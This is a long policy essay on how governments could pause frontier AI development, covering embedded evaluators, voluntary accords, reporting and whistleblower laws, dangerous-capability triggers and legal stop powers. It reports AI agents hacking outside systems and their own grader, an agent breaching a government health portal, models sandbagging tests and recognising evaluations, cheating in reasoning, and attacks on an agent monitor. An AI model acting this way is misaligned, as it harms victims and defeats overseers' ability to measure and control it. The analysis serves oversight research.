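The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

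METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

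This is the fourth item on the list above, and no law would have produced it. But readers can't check how METR reached its answer. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

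What a company publishes can differ significantly from what it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

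Both versions are defensible, but an official reading the public one would have thought the company was further from its own early-warning threshold than it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

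### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The largest American banks have government examiners on site all year. These examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices. METR has neither power. A bank also can't choose to cancel part of an examination midway.

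Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Huamani and Chan that such auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settle and publish their commitments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries more about who writes the standards. He thinks Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on the rules and on how fast everyone may advance. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but he is right that checking a company against its own promises doesn't make those promises adequate.

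Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Anthropic can withdraw this access at any time.

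METR's published work suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. It drew attention to the redactions and contradicted Anthropic on the early-warning threshold. Earlier, in a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Funding isn't an obvious problem either, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its reliance on companies for access is harder to defend. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, a risk that bank examiners don't face.

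Another difference is that bank examiners publish much less than METR does, because their reports are confidential by law. Bank supervision can still work because the examiners report to an agency that sees everything and can act on it. METR can tell the public a good deal but reports to no such agency, so when Anthropic redacts a number, no official sees it either. For a pause, giving a government the full report would help more than giving the public a slightly longer one.

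Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a five-part federal law to include such evaluators, though he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A law could meet Tabassi's objection by taking away the companies' power to choose, limit and dismiss their evaluators.

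OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic's example. METR's published work there includes a narrower exercise, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

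### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises from companies to disclosure laws. On 4 August, officials met the leading companies and settled a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published the framework. Under it, companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. A model that stays inside the company has no release date, so the framework does little to help officials learn about internal use.

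On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

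1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
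4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is broader than a release test because it covers training as well as released models. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the signatories did not promise to report to the government or publish anything. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

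### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents' task was unrelated to their targets, and they also tried to hack the program that scored their work. Amodei writes that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

OpenAI explained in early August how the agents had coordinated, and METR published its own investigation on 26 August. Members of Congress and their staff could then question the people involved. The House science committee met with OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Anthropic on 15 September, and METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

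Within about two months, outsiders had a detailed account from somebody other than OpenAI. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that she thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can, although METR did not release its prompts or code. Still, the victim was a well-known technology company that could have disclosed the incident itself, which must have made silence less attractive.

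The other case went much worse. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If governments had agreed to pause after any such breach, the pause would have started about three months late.

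The reporting laws might not have helped. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Medicare breach apparently caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on the grader might qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. RAISE was not yet in force. Even a report that met California's 15-day deadline would have gone to the state government, and SB 53 does not require a developer to tell a foreign government that its agent has broken into that government's systems.

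A pause agreement would therefore need a broader definition of an incident, one that includes unauthorised access without injury, and a duty to tell the victim. (The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for incidents, but that is a channel between governments and depends on somebody telling the government first.)

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about safety problems before anyone outside the company does. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who had heard those warnings in the spring could have asked questions before the incidents in June and July.

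SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

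The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who notices that AI agents have taken over most of the research may not qualify. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, but fast automated research is legal. Once a pause law forbade training above some level, the general law would also protect employees in California who reported a secret run above that level.

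New York's act has no matching protection. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but most frontier developers' staff work in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to legislate whistleblower protection together with incident reporting and transparency about automated research. A federal law could protect staff in every state, and should probably cover contractors and people outside the safety teams.

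### Publishing nearly all research

All the arrangements so far depend on someone inside the company passing selected facts to someone outside. Cotra thinks this is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish their evidence along with their conclusions. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one.

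The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, goes much further. Under what it calls total research transparency, companies would publish all their training code and algorithms but keep the model weights (the parameters) and some of the data secret. The project intends this for an internationally agreed slowdown. Regulators in each country could see what the others allow, and outside experts could help write rules more precise than a simple cap on compute. Companies would also have less reason to race, because competitors could quickly copy any improvement.

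The obvious cost is that secret projects could copy it too. One of the plan's writers has made rough guesses for three levels of openness:

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of capability progress that leaks to secret projects | Share of safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Selected auditors who live and work in isolation and send out redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
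| Algorithmic security | Isolated auditors who can send out little more than a periodic yes or no | 7% | 0% |

The 38% figure assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. It also assumes that about two thirds of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, but only 10% of the progress from compute, which a thief could exploit only by stealing the finished weights. These are one person's estimates, and the even split could easily be wrong. If algorithms and data contributed three quarters of progress, the same leak rates would give about 53%.

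Leaks matter more if hidden chips exist, because a secret cluster could do more with the same hardware if the best methods were freely available. The authorities would then have to look for smaller sites. The project accepts this risk because it expects officials to guard chips and weights closely, and because the safety rules would slow the discovery of better algorithms. Its median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Based on Epoch AI's count of roughly 20.2 million chips, that is about 100,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month.

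Companies would lose trade secrets that cost billions of dollars to develop, and might sue for compensation. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, so the project suggests large public subsidies or temporary patents for safety methods. Anthropic would not let METR publish most of its key evidence about research speed, so it seems very unlikely that any leading developer would publish its training code voluntarily. A government could compel its own companies to publish, but if it acted alone, it would give their methods to every foreign rival.

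## Dangerous-capability tests as the trigger for a pause

Officials who can see what is happening inside an AI company still need a trigger, a finding chosen in advance that should make them order a pause. The trigger can be an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system, but by then some of the harm has usually happened. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, may give an earlier warning.

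A pause that starts only when tests find a dangerous capability is often called a conditional pause. Nobody has to stop until there is evidence of danger, so it should attract more support than an immediate pause. It also gives safety researchers a chance to study stronger models before the pause begins. But it only works if the tests detect the danger in time.

### From a feared harm to an order

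Suppose a government fears that a model will let an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Evaluators can't test that on a real hospital, so they might build copies of five hospital networks and tell the model to break in, move from one machine to the next and lock the patient records. The test will exaggerate the danger if the copies lack a real hospital's alarms and security staff, and understate it if they leave out the old, badly maintained equipment that many hospitals have.

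The evaluators then have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, and someone who steals it can train the refusals away. So the evaluators should test a version that doesn't refuse, give it hacking tools, and let it make as many attempts as a determined attacker would. Poor elicitation makes any model look safer, whether or not the evaluators intend it.

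Next they set a threshold, for example that the model takes over three of the five networks in at least half of its attempts. The threshold should be some way below the level the government fears, because tests are imprecise and models keep improving while people argue about the results. Finally, the rule has to specify who receives the result, how long they have to confirm it and what must stop, because otherwise a model can cross the threshold without anyone acting on it.

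Something like that may have occurred in November. Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research is about twice the earlier pace. METR's estimate was also about twofold, but its plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3, so it could not show whether the company had crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. No outside body was responsible for deciding whether it had, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment.

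### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposes a way for a test result to trigger a pause across the whole industry. It appeared in September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for an immediate pause. The scheme begins with tests of every frontier model. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way and restricts access to any that customers already use. Developers can't restrict access to a model whose weights anyone can download, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private. They would also stop publishing related research, though Alaga and Schuett are less certain about this requirement.

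The developer or an auditor then tells the other developers, who also stop work on similar models. The paper does not define "similar", which leaves a large gap in the scheme. Two models might have the same size but different training data, and a company with billions of dollars at stake will use a difference like that to argue that its model is not covered.

During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

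| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes a developer stop | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or an outside tester | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties, which the developers enforce on each other | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | Each developer's agreement with the auditor | The auditor |
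| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A law, with a regulator that can investigate and impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start but the least reliable. A contract binds developers more firmly, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They think a single auditor comes closest to being both useful and realistic, and they want the law to require pauses eventually. They also admit that some developers would have reasons to abuse the scheme, since a leading company might declare a model dangerous to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one might want a pause to catch up.

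Competition law is a serious obstacle, especially for the contract. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. An agreement between rivals to hold back their best products is roughly what these laws are meant to prevent, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make separate promises without discussing them, or let an auditor report a failed test to the others.

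They say they are not antitrust experts, and an auditor may not solve the antitrust problem, because American courts can treat rivals' matching agreements with one middleman as a conspiracy among the rivals. They did so with Apple and five publishers over e-book prices. A legal duty to pause avoids this problem because each company obeys the government rather than making an agreement with its competitors. Governments could also exempt the companies' agreements from antitrust law.

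### What companies have promised since

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Companies have since adopted parts of the voluntary version. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each kind of danger, and commits the company to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

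In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In the third version, in February 2026, it no longer promised to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That is a reason for developers to coordinate, but no group of them has agreed to stop when a rival's model fails a test. METR already tests models from several companies and could act as the mutual auditor, but none of them has given it the power to start a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training this September in response to incidents, not test results.

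### Testing whether AI can do AI research

For a pause, the most important tests are probably those of AI research, because a model that could do the research unaided would bring every other danger closer. METR's main measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. The model then attempts the tasks, and the evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

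chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

where task length is the human time and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half. So a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, however long the model itself needs. It is more reliable on shorter tasks. If k is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a quarter as long, or just under 7 hours. A trigger based on time horizons therefore has to state the success rate.

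METR's latest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks, and some open-ended ones, to METR's largely software-based collection. On tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, whereas in METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

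Models did worse where success depends on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where every model a year ago was "clearly below the bar".

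Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Some critics think time horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff had given to models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried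 six models on its employees' work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

If Naam is right, a trigger based on METR's chart could go off long before AI can run a research laboratory. This problem is smaller for hacking, because a break-in either works or doesn't, so a test with a checkable answer is quite realistic. For research, a sensible trigger would combine the test score with evidence from inside companies, such as METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models.

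### Biology and hacking

Tests of biological knowledge have a similar problem, since a model that answers expert questions about viruses may not help anyone make one. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly gave some of 153 novices access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet. The participants then attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

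About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core set of tasks, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or more than doubled the novices' chances. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out in February 2026.

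Trials like this are the best evidence on whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work, but they are too slow to be the only trigger for a pause. Companies rely on faster tests and expert judgement. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

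OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definite proof that the model had reached that level and applied the extra safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic now offers one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos 5.2.

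In all these cases the company responded to a dangerous capability with safeguards or restricted access, and kept developing stronger models. That may be reasonable while the safeguards hold. It also means that no threshold in use has yet triggered a pause.

### How early the trigger has to be

Models improve while officials prepare to act, so the trigger has to be well below the level they fear. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

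trigger = feared level / 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose testing, review and a legal order take six months in total. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2 times, before anyone stops. The trigger must therefore be at roughly a third of the feared level. Both the delay and the doubling time make a large difference:

| Delay before the stop | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
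|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% of the feared level | 68% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |

Six months is a reasonable guess. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, even though that process involved no regulator, appeal or court. If a law settled in advance who may order a stop and on what evidence, officials could act faster and would not need such an early trigger.

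Suppose a government fears a model with a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a six-month delay, the trigger should be set at about 50 hours. Public models have reached 27 hours and, on the current trend, would pass 50 in about three months. Companies' internal models may get there sooner.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so horizons would still grow about threefold in six months. But the measured horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To be reasonably sure that the true horizon is below 50 hours, the government would have to act at a measured horizon of about 22 hours, which public models have already passed.

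The calculation also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that this is wrong for short tasks. He concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds fairly well above 30 minutes, so it is probably acceptable for current models.

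An early trigger brings more false alarms, and under coordinated pausing each one would stop several companies. If evaluators test 20 frontier models a year and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a given year is about one in three. A second, independent test would prevent most of these pauses, but it would also take time, so the trigger would have to be set even earlier.

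### How tests can mislead

One problem is that models are reaching the top of the available tests. A test that a model nearly always passes gives only a lower bound on its ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that METR had used a nearly exhausted set of tasks to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set the trigger at 24 hours, the model's true horizon could have been far below the trigger or almost three times as long.

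METR's new tasks help, but long tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. Evaluators therefore often estimate how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

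Evaluators can get around part of this by measuring how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The test has no maximum score, so it should stay useful for longer, but it covers only one task. Because it compares two models with each other, it also doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

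More worryingly, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the models' arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which normally scored 99%, scored 34%. A model whose goals favour continued development would have a similar reason to underperform on a test that could trigger a pause.

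Evaluators can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model gave METR more confidence. These checks address the problem well as long as models reason openly and companies answer honestly. METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

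Developers may also game the tests by training a model on similar tasks until it passes without becoming any safer. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret questions and long tests that involve people at several stages, which are harder to prepare for.

Even an accurate test result can go out of date, because a finished model can still be improved. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) examined techniques such as further training and better tools. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Alaga and Schuett point out that outside evaluators in 2023 tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released.

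One proposal is to check a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the model's parameters, which changes if any parameter does. This would prove that the released model is the one that was tested, but it wouldn't detect better tools or instructions used with the model. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the tests regularly and leave a larger safety margin for improvements that nobody has found yet.

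### Evidence for ending a pause

A single success can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but no number of failures can rule it out. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. These figures apply only to the methods the evaluators tried, so someone with better methods might succeed more often.

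Passing a test is weak evidence for lifting a pause, especially if the model failed an earlier version of the test. Alaga and Schuett think the safety threshold might need to be higher than the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests. They expect that whoever decides whether to lift the pause will need some discretion.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) helps identify what else the decision needs by setting out four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Before a pause, developers mostly rely on the first argument. Once a model has failed a dangerous-capability test, its developer can no longer use that argument without removing the dangerous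 ability.

The developer then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy. Evidence for the safeguards could include the results of repeated attacks by outside experts, records of how often monitoring caught those attacks, and proof that thieves could not take the weights. Evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to get, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Some dangers also depend on conditions outside the laboratory. For example, a model's hacking ability becomes less dangerous if software companies have repaired the flaws it can exploit.

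Even strong evidence about the paused model is of little use in judging its successors, which a general pause on training is mainly meant to prevent. Alaga and Schuett also warn that capability could jump suddenly after the pause if larger training runs use better methods developed during it.

Lifting the pause in stages would be safer. The authorities could permit training up to a somewhat higher level, test the resulting models with the newest methods, and allow the next step only if the models stay below the trigger. A developer whose own models passed every test has little patience for an investigation into another company's, so the rules for resuming should be set before the pause begins, and developers should not be the ones applying them.

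## Government expertise and legal power to order a stop

If developers shouldn't decide when a pause begins and ends, governments will have to. Suppose an evaluator tells an official that a half-trained model seems to have copied itself out of the company's network. The government needs people who understand the logs well enough to tell an escape from a software fault. Officials must then decide what to do, probably within hours and while the company's own experts offer a harmless explanation. If they order a stop, the order needs a legal basis strong enough that the company's lawyers can't delay it for months.

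A government can have one of these three capacities without the others. Britain, for example, can test models but can't order a developer to do anything. China can compel a company within days but mostly examines its models for other things.

### The bodies that test models

The sizes in the table are approximate and date from 2025 or early 2026.

| Body | Size | Access to models | What it can order |
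|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff, many of whom don't work on frontier models | A legal right to documents and to test models on the EU market | Through the European Commission, safety measures or withdrawal from the market |
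| Cyberspace Administration of China | No published figure for AI | Companies must submit public chatbots for assessment | Suspension of a service |

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mainly does research and sets technical standards. The British institute has roughly eight times CAISI's budget and is probably the strongest of the four at technical testing. Like METR, both depend on the companies' goodwill, so a developer can stop sending them models.

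The Chinese assessment is compulsory but mostly covers political content. China also has an AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes that takes part in international discussions but does not regulate anyone.

American legislators haven't settled which government office should have the technical expertise. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on CAISI. Their July bill would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its summary doesn't mention CAISI. If that official had to hire a new technical staff, the office would have legal powers well before it had the people to use them competently.

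### Who could stop a training run today

No official in the United States, the EU or Britain has a legal power designed for ordering a stop. Officials would have to adapt laws written for other purposes.

**United States.** The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. That is plausible in practice because there are so few companies, though the law is less clear. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the project mentions the Defense Production Act as one way to control the supply of compute, but accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress.

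The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put national-defence orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate scarce materials. A president might use it to claim a developer's chips, but the Act contains no provision for stopping a company from using equipment it owns. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for many sanctions, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president who acted without clear authority would risk losing in the Supreme Court, as Harry Truman did in 1952, eight weeks after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

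The other route is an injunction, a court order to stop. A federal judge can issue a temporary one within days. The party asking for it normally has to show that it will probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the harm to both sides and the public interest. The party must also identify a law that the company is breaking, but training a large model is legal.

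**European Union.** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It would first have to gather evidence and hear from the company, which could easily take months.

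These powers apply to the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and most of the largest training runs take place in the United States. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model from European customers, but its developer could continue training the next one.

**United Kingdom.** Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. They must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law isn't enough. Ministers could act within a day or so, but the regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them, and expire after 30 days in any case. No government has used this part of the Act, and it wouldn't apply to data centres outside the UK.

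**China.** The rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public, but exempt research that isn't offered to the public. In practice the authorities have far more power than these rules give them. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi on data security grounds, four days after the company's shares began trading in New York. The authorities could presumably order a halt to a training run as quickly, with little public evidence and no real prospect of a successful appeal. But they may not know early enough which run to stop.

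### What the US government would have to show

Several American proposals of 2026 would create a proper power to stop a developer. They disagree most about how much evidence it should take.

The main bill before Congress is Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several stages:

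1. A licensed outside evaluator who finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs the full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
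4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, an issue that most plans for a pause neglect. A company that ignored a 90-day order could owe $900 million for a single continuing violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime. If everything worked as drafted, officials could issue an order within a week of the evaluator's discovery. They could then set the trigger much closer to the level they fear than a six-month delay would allow.

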